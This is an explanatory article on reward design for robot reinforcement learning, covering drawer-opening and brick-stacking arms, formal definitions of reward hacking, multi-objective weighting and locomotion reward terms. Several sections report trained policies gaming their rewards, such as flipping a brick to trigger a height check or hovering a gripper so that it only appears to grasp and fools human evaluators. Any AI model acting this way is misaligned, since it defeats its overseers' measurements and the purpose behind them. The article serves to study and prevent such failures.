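# Reward design for robot learning: combining learned rewards, demonstrations, constraints and evaluation to limit reward hacking

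## How robots learn from reward, and what reward hacking is

Reward design is the choice of what a robot gets credit for while it learns. In reinforcement learning (RL), a robot tries actions, receives a number for each, and changes its behaviour to increase the total. The reward function is the rule that produces these numbers, and engineers either write it by hand or train a model to supply it. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotics*, Tang, Abbatematteo and colleagues (2025) credit RL with champion-level drone racing and with the walking controllers of several commercial four-legged robots. They found RL less successful in varied work such as pick-and-place than in tasks for which engineers can design a detailed reward in advance. A robot can also score well on a poor reward function while doing the wrong thing.

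### One task through the training loop

In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained policies in simulation to control a robot arm in front of a cabinet, given the instruction "open the middle drawer", and then ran them on a physical arm. A policy is the learned controller that maps what the robot senses to what it does next. Each recorded attempt, called a rollout, lasts 300 simulator steps. During a rollout, the policy receives an observation 75 times, consisting of two camera images and readings of the robot's own state, and each time outputs a short sequence of actions. The arm carries out the first four, the simulator computes where everything has moved, and the policy receives its next observation. The attempt succeeds if the middle drawer ends at least 54 mm open.

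Write $r_t$ for the reward at decision $t$, counting from 0. Training tries to raise the expected return, which is the discounted sum of these rewards, averaged over the policy's rollouts. For the 75 decisions of the drawer task it is

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[\, r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots + \gamma^{74} r_{74} \,\big]$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy, $\mathbb{E}_{\pi}$ is the average over its rollouts, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Luo and colleagues set it to 0.999, so a reward of 1 at the last of the 75 decisions still counts for about 0.93 at the first. With a discount factor of 0.9, it would count for only 0.0004, and the early movements that bring the gripper to the right handle would get almost no credit for opening the drawer.

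In each iteration, the policy produces a batch of 126 rollouts, or 9,450 decisions, so forty iterations use 5,040 rollouts. A second network, the value network, estimates the expected return from each situation. The training algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), makes actions more likely where the outcome exceeded that estimate and less likely where it fell short. It clips each change so that one batch cannot move the policy far. When Luo and colleagues used the simulator's own measurement of the drawer as the reward, success rose by 13.9 percentage points from 17.2%.

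That measurement is a completion score, which depends on how far the middle drawer is open and reaches 1 at 54 mm. The policy can receive it as a sparse or a dense reward. A sparse reward is zero for the first 74 decisions and then equals the score at the end. A dense reward comes at every decision and equals the change in the score since the previous decision. Pulling the drawer from 20 to 27 mm gives a reward of 0.13, and letting it slide back gives −0.13. Before discounting, the dense rewards add up to the final score minus the initial one, so a policy gains nothing by moving the drawer back and forth.

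Sparse rewards are simple to state but can leave a policy with nothing to learn from. Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017), in *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, trained a simulated arm to pick up one Lego Duplo brick and stack it on another. When the only reward was 1 for a finished stack, the arm never learned the task, because random movement almost never stacks two bricks. The team then added 0.125 for bringing the fingers to the brick, 0.25 for lifting it, and terms that grew as the fingers neared the brick and the brick neared its target. With all of these rewards, the arm learned the whole task. But each added term is another chance to make a mistake, and Popov and colleagues made mistakes in some of theirs.

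Most of this training happens in simulation, because five thousand attempts on a real cabinet would require someone to close the drawer five thousand times. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2025) describes simulators that run thousands of robots in parallel, faster than real time and without the risk of breaking hardware. But simulators only approximate friction, contact and flexing parts, so policies often do worse on real robots. The drawer policy that succeeded in 17.2% of simulated rollouts succeeded in 10.8% of trials on the physical arm. After training on the completion score, the success rates were about 31% in simulation and 20% on the arm.

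Training directly on a robot avoids that loss and can be quick with help. *LeRobot* (Cadene, Aliberts and colleagues, 2026), a paper on an open-source robot-learning library, cites a system that reached near-perfect success on difficult manipulation tasks in one to two hours of real-world training. The system used earlier data, a learned classifier for the reward, and a person who stepped in to correct the robot.

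### Starting from demonstrations

The drawer policy had already learned from demonstrations, so it did not begin with random movement. Demonstrations are recorded examples of the task, usually made by a person steering the robot. Behaviour cloning trains a network to take what the robot sensed at each recorded moment and output the action the person made it perform. Cadene and colleagues point out that this removes the need to design a reward and reduces the risk of letting a robot explore. It does not guarantee competence, though. Luo and colleagues got a success rate of 17.2% from supervised training alone.

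People also do the same task in different ways. If half the demonstrations approach a handle from the left and half from the right, a network that outputs the average will drive the gripper straight into it. Diffusion policies deal with this by learning the full distribution of recorded actions. To produce a sequence of actions, they start from random numbers and remove noise in several steps, each conditioned on the current observation. The drawer policy is a diffusion policy whose noise-removing network has 251.7 million parameters. To fine-tune it with RL, Luo and colleagues treated each noise-removal step as a decision that PPO could adjust.

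A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a larger policy that also takes a written instruction. *Z-1* (2026) describes it as one policy for language understanding, visual perception and action generation. A VLA can distinguish "open the upper drawer" from "open the middle drawer", whereas a single-task policy does only the task fixed by its training data. VLAs also start by learning from demonstrations, and developers increasingly add RL afterwards, in a stage called post-training. Wang, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *VLA Model Post-Training via Action-Chunked PPO and Self Behavior Cloning*, name sparse rewards and unstable training as the two main practical obstacles at this stage.

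Once RL begins, a policy can drift far from the demonstrations. Designers often limit this drift with a KL penalty. They subtract from the reward a multiple of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much the policy's probabilities for possible behaviours differ from those of a reference policy, usually the cloned one. The penalty is small for movements the reference policy often makes and large for movements it would almost never make. A heavy penalty preserves the demonstrators' habits, including the bad ones, while a light one lets the policy find better ways to open the drawer, but also ways to score without opening it. The best policy under such a penalty has an exact formula, so researchers can estimate from the reference policy's rollouts which behaviours training will make more common.

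### What counts as reward hacking

Nearly every reward in robotics is a proxy, meaning that it stands in for what the designers want but only partly matches it. Reward hacking occurs when a robot increases its proxy reward through behaviour that does not serve the designers' goal, or that harms it. Detecting this requires a second measurement, called a ground-truth reward, which in experiments comes from the simulator's true state or from a person.

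Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition. It concerns a pair of reward functions and a set of policies. The pair is hackable if the set contains two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ such that

$$J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi) < J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_{\text{true}}(\pi) > J_{\text{true}}(\pi')$$

A proxy and a true reward are a hackable pair if some change of policy raises the proxy reward but lowers the true reward. Suppose the proxy gives 1 for opening any drawer and the true reward gives 1 only for opening the middle one. A policy that opens the middle drawer half the time, and otherwise does nothing, averages 0.5 on both. Switching to a policy that always opens the upper drawer raises the proxy reward to 1 and lowers the true reward to 0.

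A reward can leave out part of what the owner wants without being hackable. Skalse and colleagues describe a cleaning robot whose owner values three rooms equally. If the reward covers only the attic and the bedroom, a higher-scoring choice of rooms is never worse for the owner. If it covers only the attic, the robot scores more by cleaning the attic alone than by cleaning the other two rooms, which the owner would prefer. The first reward is unhackable only because the robot has a short list of fixed options. Once a policy may also act at random, in any proportions, two reward functions are unhackable only if they rank all policies identically or one of them is constant. Because the return is a weighted sum of how often a policy visits each situation, two functions with different weights will rank some pair of mixed policies differently.

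By that standard, almost every robot reward is hackable, so the definition is better at showing that hacking is possible than that it has happened. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, call it too restrictive and propose a test tied to a base policy, such as the cloned one. Under this test, hacking occurs when a proxy correlates with the true reward on the base policy's behaviour, but optimizing the proxy leads to a lower true reward than the base policy achieved. This fits practice better, but the result depends on what the true reward includes. Suppose a policy learns to open the middle drawer more often, as intended, but also opens the upper drawer more often. If the true reward counts only successes, it has gone up, so the test finds no hacking, though the cabinet's owner might disagree. For robots, it is more useful to define hacking broadly, as behaviour that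 earns reward without serving the reward's purpose.

### Two early cases

The two best-known robot examples date from 2017 and involved simulated machines. In the first, Popov and colleagues trained an arm to stack bricks. Their published reward gives 0.25 once the brick is at least 3 cm above the table, a height they describe as "only possible if the arm is holding the brick". That is true only if the height is measured at a suitable point on the brick. In one version it was measured at an unsuitable point, and the arm collected the grasping reward by flipping the brick over. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, identify the point as the brick's bottom face, which rises when the brick lands on its back. Popov and colleagues also saw an arm hold on to its brick without stacking it, because letting go would have ended the grasping reward before the stacking reward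 began.

In the second case, the error came from human evaluators rather than code. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, had people choose the better of two short video clips, fitted a reward function to those choices, and trained policies to increase the learned reward. OpenAI's post announcing the method, *Learning from human preferences* (2017), describes a robot that was supposed to grasp objects but instead placed its gripper between the camera and the object, where it only appeared to be grasping. This was hard to distinguish from a real grasp on a flat image, so the evaluators approved it, and the learned reward reproduced their mistake. The researchers solved the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene to help people judge depth.

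This robot's training strengthened whatever movements scored well, and hovering in front of the object is easier than gripping it. Krakovna and colleagues write that the robot learned to fool the evaluator, but this requires no intention to deceive. In the first case, the proxy that diverged from the goal was a formula, and in the second it was the view from one camera.

### Failures that are not reward hacking

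A robot can also fail for reasons other than reward hacking, and the remedies differ. Popov and colleagues' robot arm learned nothing from a reward for finishing a stack because it never came across that reward. The same reward sufficed once the team started rollouts at points along successful attempts, with the brick already in reach or in hand, which shows that the reward was correct. Exploration had failed, and the sign of such a failure is a score that stays flat.

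Failures caused by an inaccurate simulator are harder to tell from reward hacking, because the policy exploits the simulator's errors. Krakovna and colleagues describe a simulated walker that hooked its legs together and slid along the ground. They count this as specification gaming, their term for satisfying an objective as written without achieving its purpose. Aljalbout and colleagues treat such exploits as part of the reality gap, the difference between the simulated and real environments. The second view is more practical here, because the fix is to correct the simulator's physics. The telltale sign of this problem is a policy that does well in simulation on both the proxy and the ground truth, then fails on the robot.

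A robot can fail because it hasn't learned the task well, even if its reward has no flaw. Before any RL, Luo and colleagues' cloned policy opened the upper drawer instead of the middle one in 14.1% of rollouts, and in another 69% it opened neither far enough to count. These failures could not be reward hacking, because the policy had not yet been trained on a reward. Opening the wrong drawer is evidence of hacking only if it becomes more frequent after training on the proxy reward than after the same amount of training on a ground-truth reward, starting from the same policy, so a video of the error alone proves little.

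### What the objective has to cover

The owner wants the arm to do more than open the drawer. The first aim is task success, measured by whether the drawer is open at least 54 mm at the end of the rollout. The second is safety, which an engineer could track as the highest force the arm exerts on anything other than the handle. The third is human preference about how the arm moves, including whether it looks smooth, careful or alarming. This can be measured as the share of paired videos in which people choose this policy's rollout over another's. The last aim is to limit wear on the machine, which could be tracked, for instance, by recording each motor's peak temperature.

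These measurements come from different instruments, and one can miss what another detects. Christiano and colleagues used standard simulated tasks that penalize large torques, the turning forces at the joints, but they removed the penalty because a person watching a video cannot see torque. A policy could therefore be preferred in every comparison while straining the robot's motors. Training in simulation may not expose the damage either, because simulators typically leave out component wear, as Aljalbout and colleagues note.

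## Why success, safety, preference and wear do not fit into one number

An aim is easy to express as a reward if it has the same form as the expected return, which sums a quantity over the steps of each rollout and averages the sums over rollouts. Task success has this form because each rollout counts as 1 or 0 and the average is the success rate.

Safety depends on peak force and on rare events. One hard blow is worse than ten light touches, even if their forces add up to the same total. Rare blows also barely change an average. If the arm hits something hard once in 1,000 rollouts, a batch of 126 rollouts, the size used in the drawer experiment, has an 88% chance of containing no such blow, so most batches contain no examples to learn from. If the designer sets the penalty for a blow equal to the reward for ten successes, a policy gains as much from one extra success per 100 rollouts as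 from never hitting anything hard again.

Human preference is an ordering. People can say which of two videos they prefer, but they find it harder to say by how much, and they disagree. Suppose three people rank a fast motion, a smooth one and one that keeps its distance from them. From best to worst, Ana ranks them fast, smooth, distant; Ben ranks them smooth, distant, fast; and Chloe ranks them distant, fast, smooth. Two of the three prefer fast to smooth, two prefer smooth to distant, and two prefer distant to fast. No set of scores for the three motions can match all three majorities.

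Wear builds up over months, and the robot stops working when its first part fails. Suppose a straight pull on the handle uses up 2% of the shoulder motor's life and 2% of the wrist motor's each month, while a twisting pull uses up 0.5% and 3%. A reward that penalises total wear across the joints would favour the twisting pull, even though the arm would break down after about 33 months instead of 50.

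### Three policies and one weight

Scalarization turns several objectives into one number, most often by a weighted sum. With a weight $w$ between 0 and 1 on success, the score of a policy $\pi$ is

$$U_w(\pi) = w\,S(\pi) + (1-w)\,L(\pi)$$

where $S$ is its success rate and $L$ is the machine's lifetime as a fraction of a ten-year target. Imagine three policies for the drawer. Policy A yanks the handle. It succeeds in 95% of rollouts and wears the arm out in two years, so its scores are (0.95, 0.20). Policy C pulls so gently that the arm lasts nine and a half years, but it opens the drawer only 30% of the time, for scores of (0.30, 0.95). Policy B lies between them at (0.60, 0.50).

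An owner might well choose B, the only policy that reaches 0.50 on both measures. To make training choose it, the engineer needs a weight under which B outscores the other two:

$$0.60w + 0.50(1-w) > 0.95w + 0.20(1-w) \quad\text{only if}\quad w < 0.46$$

$$0.60w + 0.50(1-w) > 0.30w + 0.95(1-w) \quad\text{only if}\quad w > 0.60$$

No weight satisfies both conditions. As $w$ rises, the best policy switches directly from C to A at about 0.54, so an engineer who tunes the weight will find the robot too cautious at 0.53 and too rough at 0.55.

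B is still a reasonable choice because neither A nor C dominates it. One policy dominates another if it does at least as well on every objective and better on at least one. A policy that no available policy dominates is efficient, or Pareto-optimal, and the Pareto front is the set of all efficient trade-offs. B is on the front, but in a concave region, and *Scalar reward is not enough* (Vamplew, Smith and colleagues, 2021) points out that no linear weighting favours solutions in such regions.

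The standard reply is to toss a coin. A robot that follows A on heads and C on tails averages (0.625, 0.575), which is better than B on both counts. In general, a robot that follows A with probability $p$ and C otherwise has expected returns of

$$J = p\,J(A) + (1-p)\,J(C)$$

so it can reach every point on the straight line between the two policies. The same holds for any pair of policies, which makes the set of achievable expected returns convex: it has no dents. For a convex set, every efficient point has some weights under which no other point scores higher. Once policies may randomize, then, a weighted sum does not rule out any efficient average.

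Even if we accept its premises, the reply has two weaknesses. First, a weight can support a trade-off without selecting it. At the weight where A and C tie, every mixture of the two scores 0.60, so training could end at any of these mixtures.

Lifetime is also not an expected sum. If the factory tosses the coin once for each robot it ships, the fleet's average life is 5.75 years. But if a single robot tosses the coin before every rollout, its arm wears at the average of the two policies' rates. A uses up half of the arm's life each year and C about a tenth, so if the same part fails under both policies, the arm lasts 3.3 years, compared with five under B.

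The engineer can therefore make B score highest by measuring wear as the fraction of the arm's life used up per year. If the score is the success rate minus twice that fraction, B scores 0.20, C 0.09 and A −0.05. Before giving up on weights, it is worth checking whether each quantity adds up over rollouts, and replacing those that do not with ones that do.

### Goals that are not averages

One number cannot express some goals, whatever units are used. Suppose a robot may press on a person with at most 60 newtons. If it presses with 20 newtons in half of its rollouts and 80 in the other half, the average of 50 is within the limit but does not protect the person in the half that exceed it.

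Other goals do concern averages but combine them in a different way. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, define four rules for ranking policies by several expected returns. Applied to the drawer policies, with the coin tossed once per robot, they give these results:

| Rule | Best of A, B and C | Best if coin tosses are allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Lexicographic: higher success wins, and lifetime only breaks ties | A | A |
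| Worst objective: only the lower of the two scores counts | B | A with probability 0.46, otherwise C: (0.60, 0.60) |
| Thresholds: count the scores that reach 0.50 | B | B ties with every mixture that reaches 0.50 on both |
| Constraint: highest success with a lifetime of at least 0.50 | B | A with probability 0.60, otherwise C: (0.69, 0.50) |

Three of the four rules rank B first, but no choice of weight does. When randomization is possible, the constraint rule selects a particular mixture of A and C, while a fixed weight can only make that mixture tie with every other mixture of the two. Constrained training methods address this by using a Lagrange multiplier to adjust the weight during training.

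Skalse and Abate prove that one reward function can reproduce a ranking of this kind only if a weighted sum of the separate rewards gives the same ranking. None of the four rules satisfies this condition except in degenerate cases, such as a threshold that every policy meets. The theorem holds the states, actions, dynamics and discount factor fixed, and it covers only Markov rewards, which depend on the current state and action and not on earlier events. The reward must also rank every policy correctly, including bad and random ones.

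The last requirement is strict but suits robotics. Skalse and Abate argue that training seldom finds the best policy in a complex environment, so a reward has to rank the mediocre policies that training does find. Even after RL with an accurate reward, the drawer policy still failed in more than two thirds of simulated rollouts.

The lexicographic rule puts safety first and uses success only to break ties. An engineer might approximate it by giving safety a weight of 1,000 and success a weight of 1. The approximation fails if some policy gains one unit of success by giving up less than a thousandth of a unit of safety, and a robot with continuous movements usually has such a policy available. A larger weight makes these exceptions smaller but doesn't remove them. A large enough weight does work for a short, fixed list of policies, because the safety differences between them can't be arbitrarily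 small.

A related problem is that a Markov reward cannot express an owner's caution about risk. A cautious owner may prefer a sure return of 5 to an even chance of 11 or nothing, although the gamble averages 5.5. Economists model this with a concave function, such as the square root, which makes each further unit count for less. The sure return is then worth 2.24 and the gamble 1.66. Skalse and Abate prove that if the discount factor is at least 0.5 and two Markov rewards rank all possible sequences of states and actions the same way, their returns differ only in scale and by a constant, so neither return can be the square root of the other. Whether a gamble is worth taking can depend on how much return the robot has already collected, and a Markov reward does not depend on that.

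Adding the return so far to the state solves this problem. The reward can then be zero until the end of the rollout, when it equals the square root of the total return. This falls outside the theorem, which applies only to a fixed set of states. It also makes learning harder, because all the reward comes at the end.

### The dispute over the reward hypothesis

In 2004 the RL researcher Richard Sutton proposed the reward hypothesis, which holds that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to maximizing the expected sum of a single reward signal. If it is true, a better choice of reward would remove the difficulties of combining success, safety, preference and wear.

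In *Reward is enough*, Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) propose that maximizing a reward in a rich environment is enough to produce the abilities that make up intelligence. People often confuse this hypothesis with Sutton's. Their example is a kitchen robot rewarded for cleanliness, which would need perception, memory, motor control and even the social skill to get children to make less mess. They write that a scalar reward can represent weighted combinations of objectives, as well as aversion to risk. They treat multi-objective learning as a special case, and they expect a solution to the general problem to cover it.

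Vamplew and colleagues answer that methods for lists of rewards are more general than methods for single rewards, because a single reward is a list with one entry. They add that weighted sums miss some trade-offs and that no scalar can represent a lexicographic ordering. A learner that observes each reward separately can also prepare for goals it does not yet have and adapt immediately when the owner's priorities change.

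The point about adapting is the most useful for robots, and it holds whether or not the reward hypothesis is true. The point about generality is less conclusive than it seems, because a robot with a list of four returns for each option still has to perform one action, so some rule must rank the lists. Both sides can be right about risk, because the environment in Silver and colleagues' framework can depend on the whole history and so can provide the memory needed for a reward that discourages risk.

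*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) defines a task as a set of acceptable policies, an ordering of policies, or an ordering of trajectories, and proves that each type includes tasks that no Markov reward can express. The proofs assume a finite environment, deterministic policies and a fixed discount factor.

One of their counterexamples translates into a rule for sparing a two-armed robot. The robot opens the upper and lower drawers in turn, and to spread the wear it should use one arm for the upper drawer and the other arm for the lower, either way round. Write LR for the policy that uses the left arm above and the right arm below, and likewise for the other three. A Markov reward pays for each drawer separately, so whatever the amounts, the returns satisfy

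$$J(LL) + J(RR) = J(LR) + J(RL)$$

If LR and RL are both optimal, then LL and RR must be optimal too, even though each wears out a single arm. The problem is again that the reward has no memory, and making it also depend on which arm the robot used last would solve this.

Using separate rewards is another solution. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) proves that several Markov rewards together can characterize any set of deterministic policies. For the two arms, one reward could count uses of the left arm and another could count uses of the right, with a minimum for each.

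Abel and colleagues found such tasks in nearly every setting they tested. They drew random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, typically with four states and three actions, and no reward could express some of the sets. The share fell as the acceptable policies became less alike.

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, took the opposite route and asked what a goal must be like for a reward to exist. They treat a goal as a preference between probability distributions over histories, a history being everything the robot observed and did. Their theorem, which they also formalized in the proof language Lean, states that a Markov reward represents the preference if and only if it obeys five axioms. When it does, the value $u$ of a history made up of a step $t$ followed by the rest $h$ is

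$$u(t \cdot h) = r(t) + \gamma(t)\,u(h)$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ may vary from step to step, which gives the designer more freedom than Skalse and Abate's fixed one. Using the axioms, we can identify exactly where each of the drawer robot's aims causes trouble.

Completeness requires that any two options can be ranked or judged equal. If an owner cannot say how a risk of injury compares with a worn-out motor, the owner's preferences are incomplete. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) argues more generally that accepting the reward hypothesis rules out goals whose parts are incomparable or have no common measure. The majority preferences of Ana, Ben and Chloe form a cycle, which violates transitivity, even though each person's own ranking is consistent.

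The independence axiom requires that mixing two options with the same third option leaves their order unchanged. Limits on averages violate it. Suppose the robot may collide in at most 10% of rollouts. A careful policy succeeds in 50% of rollouts and collides in 10%, while a bold one succeeds in 90% and collides in 15%. The careful policy is better because the bold one breaks the limit. If the robot instead stands idle in half of its rollouts under each policy, the collision rates drop to 5% and 7.5%, both within the limit, and the bold policy is better, with a success rate of 45% against 25%. Bowling and colleagues give a similar example with four histories, and show that constrained goals also violate continuity, which requires that if one option ranks between two others, some gamble on those two is exactly as good as it.

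Their fifth axiom, temporal $\gamma$-indifference, requires that adding the same first step to two histories multiplies the difference in their value by a factor that does not depend on the histories. The rule about alternating arms breaks this axiom, because using the left arm now changes which arm is better next. A penalty on the variance of the return also breaks it. Preferences that satisfy the other four axioms still have a scalar reward, but it may depend on the entire history. Bowling and colleagues can therefore answer Abel and colleagues' counterexample by adding memory to the state when a goal breaks only the fifth axiom, but adding memory does not help when a goal violates independence.

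The theorems do not contradict one another, because whether the reward hypothesis is true depends on what counts as a goal. A limit on average collisions is an ordinary engineering requirement. An engineer who has to meet a safety standard written as a limit gets little help from a defender of the hypothesis who calls the limit irrational or says that the owner really has a penalty per collision in mind.

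### Weights on real robots

Even where a weighted sum is adequate, someone has to choose the weights. Recent work on legged robots postpones this choice until after training by giving the policy the weights as an input. In *PROMO*, Mousa, Rachman and colleagues (2026) trained one policy in simulation for the Unitree Go2, a four-legged robot, with weights on following commands, keeping the body steady and saving energy. Each training rollout used a different random set of weights. The team then ran the policy on the real robot and changed only the weights.

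When the robot repeated a recorded route, lower position error came with higher energy use. With equal weights, its average error was 0.53 m and it used 125 joules per metre. With most of the weight on following commands, the error fell to 0.41 m and energy use rose to 170 joules per metre. With most of it on saving energy, energy use fell to 102 joules per metre and the error rose to 0.62 m. Each figure is an average of only five trials.

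The weights gave less control over measurements that did not correspond directly to a weight. In slow walking, a heavy weight on steadiness reduced the largest tilt only slightly, from 0.127 to 0.116 radians, while the velocity error rose from 0.33 to 2.20 m/s. In fast walking, the steadiness setting gave a smaller position error than the setting meant for following commands. An operator who increases one weight therefore needs to check the other measurements on the robot itself.

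Mousa and colleagues also tried 100 sets of weights in simulation, and 33 of them produced behaviour that another set dominated. Exact optimization would have produced none, since no policy can dominate one that maximizes a sum with positive weights. Imperfect learning probably explains much of the difference, though the policy also received fixed rewards for regular stepping and posture, which the operator could not adjust. These rewards stayed fixed because alternative designs, such as making them a fourth adjustable objective, raised the fall rate from 6% to as much as 21.8%. Mousa and colleagues acknowledge that their linear weights cannot reach trade-offs in the non-convex parts of the Pareto front, and that training raises average returns without directly limiting the worst outcomes.

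The best weights can also change from second to second. In *Transporting Unsecured Stacked Payloads with a Quadrupedal Robot via Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Namura, Hiromoto and colleagues (2026) had the same model of robot carry loose boxes on a flat board over slopes and steps. They trained a policy that takes the weight on the payload objective as input, and then a small network that resets this weight every 0.08 seconds using the robot's own joint and motion readings. In one run the weight was about 0.95 while the robot stood still, between 0.5 and 0.7 as it walked on flat ground, about 0.8 going up a slope and about 0.9 going down.

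This robot completed 68 of 80 real trials, while a policy trained with fixed reward weights completed 54. Adjusting the weight explains only part of the difference, because the adjustable policy also trained in twice as many parallel simulations and with a penalty for dropped boxes that the fixed-weight policy did not have.

A comparison in simulation is more informative. The network's average success rate was 0.699, while choosing the best constant weight for each terrain and payload, with hindsight, gave 0.738. Namura and colleagues found that a single constant weight could also be competitive overall, but it could be identified only by sweeping over the same conditions used for the evaluation.

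Namura and colleagues trained the network that sets the weight on an ordinary scalar reward, which combines following the commanded speed with keeping the boxes in place. Their success shows that a short reward can be enough to steer a policy that has already learned a range of trade-offs, so it is not evidence against scalar rewards.

Sweeps are getting faster. *MO-Playground* (Janwani, Novoseller and colleagues, 2026) approximates whole sets of Pareto-efficient policies within minutes on graphics processors, including for a simulated humanoid with six objectives, among them smoothness, efficiency and arm swinging. An owner can then see what is achievable before choosing a policy. But the choice gets harder as the number of objectives grows, and the set reflects only the objectives that someone thought to measure.

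### No reward exists, or nobody can find it

When people say that one number cannot capture what a robot should do, they may mean that no adequate scalar reward exists, or that one exists but nobody can find or measure it. They often use evidence for one claim to support the other.

Skalse and Abate note that for any deterministic policy that depends only on the current state, some Markov reward makes it optimal. If policy B is such a policy, a reward of 1 for every action B would take and 0 for any other makes B optimal. This proves that a suitable reward exists, but it is almost useless for designing one, because anyone who can write down this reward already has B.

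Abel and colleagues give an algorithm that takes a finite environment and a task, and either finds a suitable reward or reports that none exists. Its running time grows polynomially with the size of the problem, but the designer must supply a complete model of the environment and say which policies are acceptable. They also prove that a task can have a suitable reward in each of several environments without having a single reward that works in all of them. So a reward tuned for a robot in one kitchen is not guaranteed to work in another.

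Setting prices is another obstacle. Abel and colleagues quote an earlier remark that it is hard to put a meaningful dollar figure on scuffing a wall or dropping a clean fork. Such a figure is mathematically possible, but the owner has never had to name one and may give a different answer if asked again.

A limit on force has to stay a separate requirement, because more data will not turn it into a weighted sum. To learn how much a scuffed wall matters, designers have to ask people or observe their choices, since a constraint does not measure this. Wear on a given part is mostly the same kind of problem as the scuffed wall. A usable scalar exists, since damage adds up over rollouts, but the designer needs a way to estimate it from what the robot can sense.

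Preference raises both problems. Comparisons can show how Ana ranks two motions, but more comparisons will not remove the cycle among her, Ben and Chloe. Skalse and Abate relate their theorem on weighted sums to a 1955 result by the economist John Harsanyi. If each person and the group rank gambles by expected utility, and the group is indifferent between any two gambles that every member finds equally good, then the group's utility must be a weighted sum of the members' utilities. A robot that serves all three people could use such a sum as its reward, but someone has to decide how much each person's preferences count.

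## Reward terms written by hand or by a language model

Walking robots usually learn from a weighted sum of terms written by an engineer, each scoring one aspect of the movement. Qian, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Thermal-Aware Locomotion Policies for an Electrically-Actuated Quadruped Robot*, list every term and weight they used to train a controller for the four-legged Unitree A1. One term limits motor temperature. They give no reasons for the other eleven, but such terms are common in the field and their purposes are fairly clear from the formulas.

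| Term | What it measures | Weight | What it discourages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Velocity tracking | $\exp(-e^2/0.25)$, where $e$ is the error in horizontal velocity | 1.0 | Standing still, or walking at the wrong speed |
| Turning-rate tracking | The same formula for the turning rate | 0.8 | Veering off course |
| Vertical velocity | Its square | −2.0 | Bouncing |
| Roll and pitch rates | Their squares | −0.05 | Rocking |
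| Orientation | Squared tilt of the body | −0.2 | Leaning |
| Body height | Squared distance from 0.3 m | −1.0 | Crouching, or walking on stretched legs |
| Foot clearance | Squared distance of each foot from a target height, times the foot's speed | −0.01 | Dragging the feet |
| Joint acceleration | Sum of squares | −0.00000025 | Violent joint movements |
| Action rate | Squared change in the actions since the last step | −0.01 | Sudden changes of command |
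| Smoothness | Squared change in that change | −0.01 | Vibration |
| Termination | Whether the rollout has ended in a fall | −200 | Falling |

The weights are hard to interpret without knowing the typical size of the quantities they multiply. If all twelve joints accelerate at 100 rad/s², the joint acceleration penalty is 0.03 per step. The penalty for a body 5 cm too low is only 0.0025, although the weight on height is four million times larger.

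### What a jerk costs

Fifty times a second, the policy outputs twelve actions, which shift the target angles of the twelve joints. Suppose the robot is walking 0.1 m/s too slowly. The tracking term then pays 0.961 instead of 1, so the error costs about 0.04 per step. If the policy can remove the error by changing all twelve actions by 0.5 at once, the action-rate term charges

$$0.01 \times 12 \times 0.5^2 = 0.03$$

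On these two terms alone, the jerk pays for itself within a single step.

If the actions are constant before and after the jump, the smoothness term adds a penalty of 0.03 at the jump and another 0.03 one step later, bringing the total penalty to 0.09. The jerk now increases the total reward only if it removes the error for at least three steps, or 0.06 seconds. Shaking all the actions back and forth by 0.5 at every step would incur a penalty of 0.15 per step, almost four times the reward for perfect tracking. The reward therefore deters vibration much more strongly than a single jerk. A real jerk would also incur penalties for joint acceleration and body movement, in amounts that depend on the robot's dynamics. An engineer could raise the weights to suppress jerks, but this would also penalize the quick steps that save a robot from falling after a push.

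### Side effects of single terms

The curve of the tracking term is flat at the top, so small errors barely reduce the reward. An error of 0.01 m/s lowers it by 0.0004. In *Beyond Reward Hacking*, Bora (2026) trained a simulated humanoid with the same curve, and the robot crept forward whenever the commanded speed was zero. At a drift of 0.2 m/s, it still received 0.85 out of 1 from the term.

Near zero, any benefit that grows in proportion to speed outweighs the tracking term. If stepping forward makes balancing easier, and this is worth 0.4 for each m/s, the robot's reward is

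$$e^{-4v^2} + 0.4v$$

which is highest at a drift of about 0.05 m/s. Bora added a penalty proportional to the speed itself, with a weight of 1.5, that applied only when the robot should stand still. The drift fell to between 0.01 and 0.04 m/s.

Leaving a term out can also distort behaviour. For training on rough terrain, Bora dropped a penalty on twisting the waist because it came from the settings for a robot that turns at the hips. The waist then stayed at its 45° limit on every step. The problem was not apparent from the training logs, where this policy had a higher reward than the corrected one (27.4 against 25.7) and fell less often (2.8% against 5.3%). Both results come from one simulated robot and one training seed.

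The fall penalty of −200 cancels the reward from 111 time steps of perfect tracking, or 2.2 seconds of walking. Kyle Morgenstein, a robotics researcher at the University of Texas at Austin, discussed a possible side effect of such penalties in a webinar for the company Humanoid. Another group's humanoid, trained to cross obstacles, kept taking small stutter steps to reorient itself, which Morgenstein calls "Drunken Robot Syndrome". He suggested that this may have made sense in simulation, where falling carries the largest penalty and the robot learns to stay upright above all else. The explanation is plausible, but Morgenstein reported no test of it, such as retraining the robot with a smaller penalty and counting its steps.

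Morgenstein prefers to pay the robot a bonus for every step it stays up. If the other terms add up to a negative number, a robot can gain by falling early, and a bonus keeps the total positive. But a bonus is a fall penalty in another form. A robot that receives $b$ per step until it falls at step $T$ collects

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t b = \frac{b}{1-\gamma} - \gamma^T\,\frac{b}{1-\gamma}$$

The first part is constant, so the bonus has the same effect as a penalty of $b/(1-\gamma)$ for falling. With a discount factor of 0.99, a bonus of 5 equals a penalty of 500.

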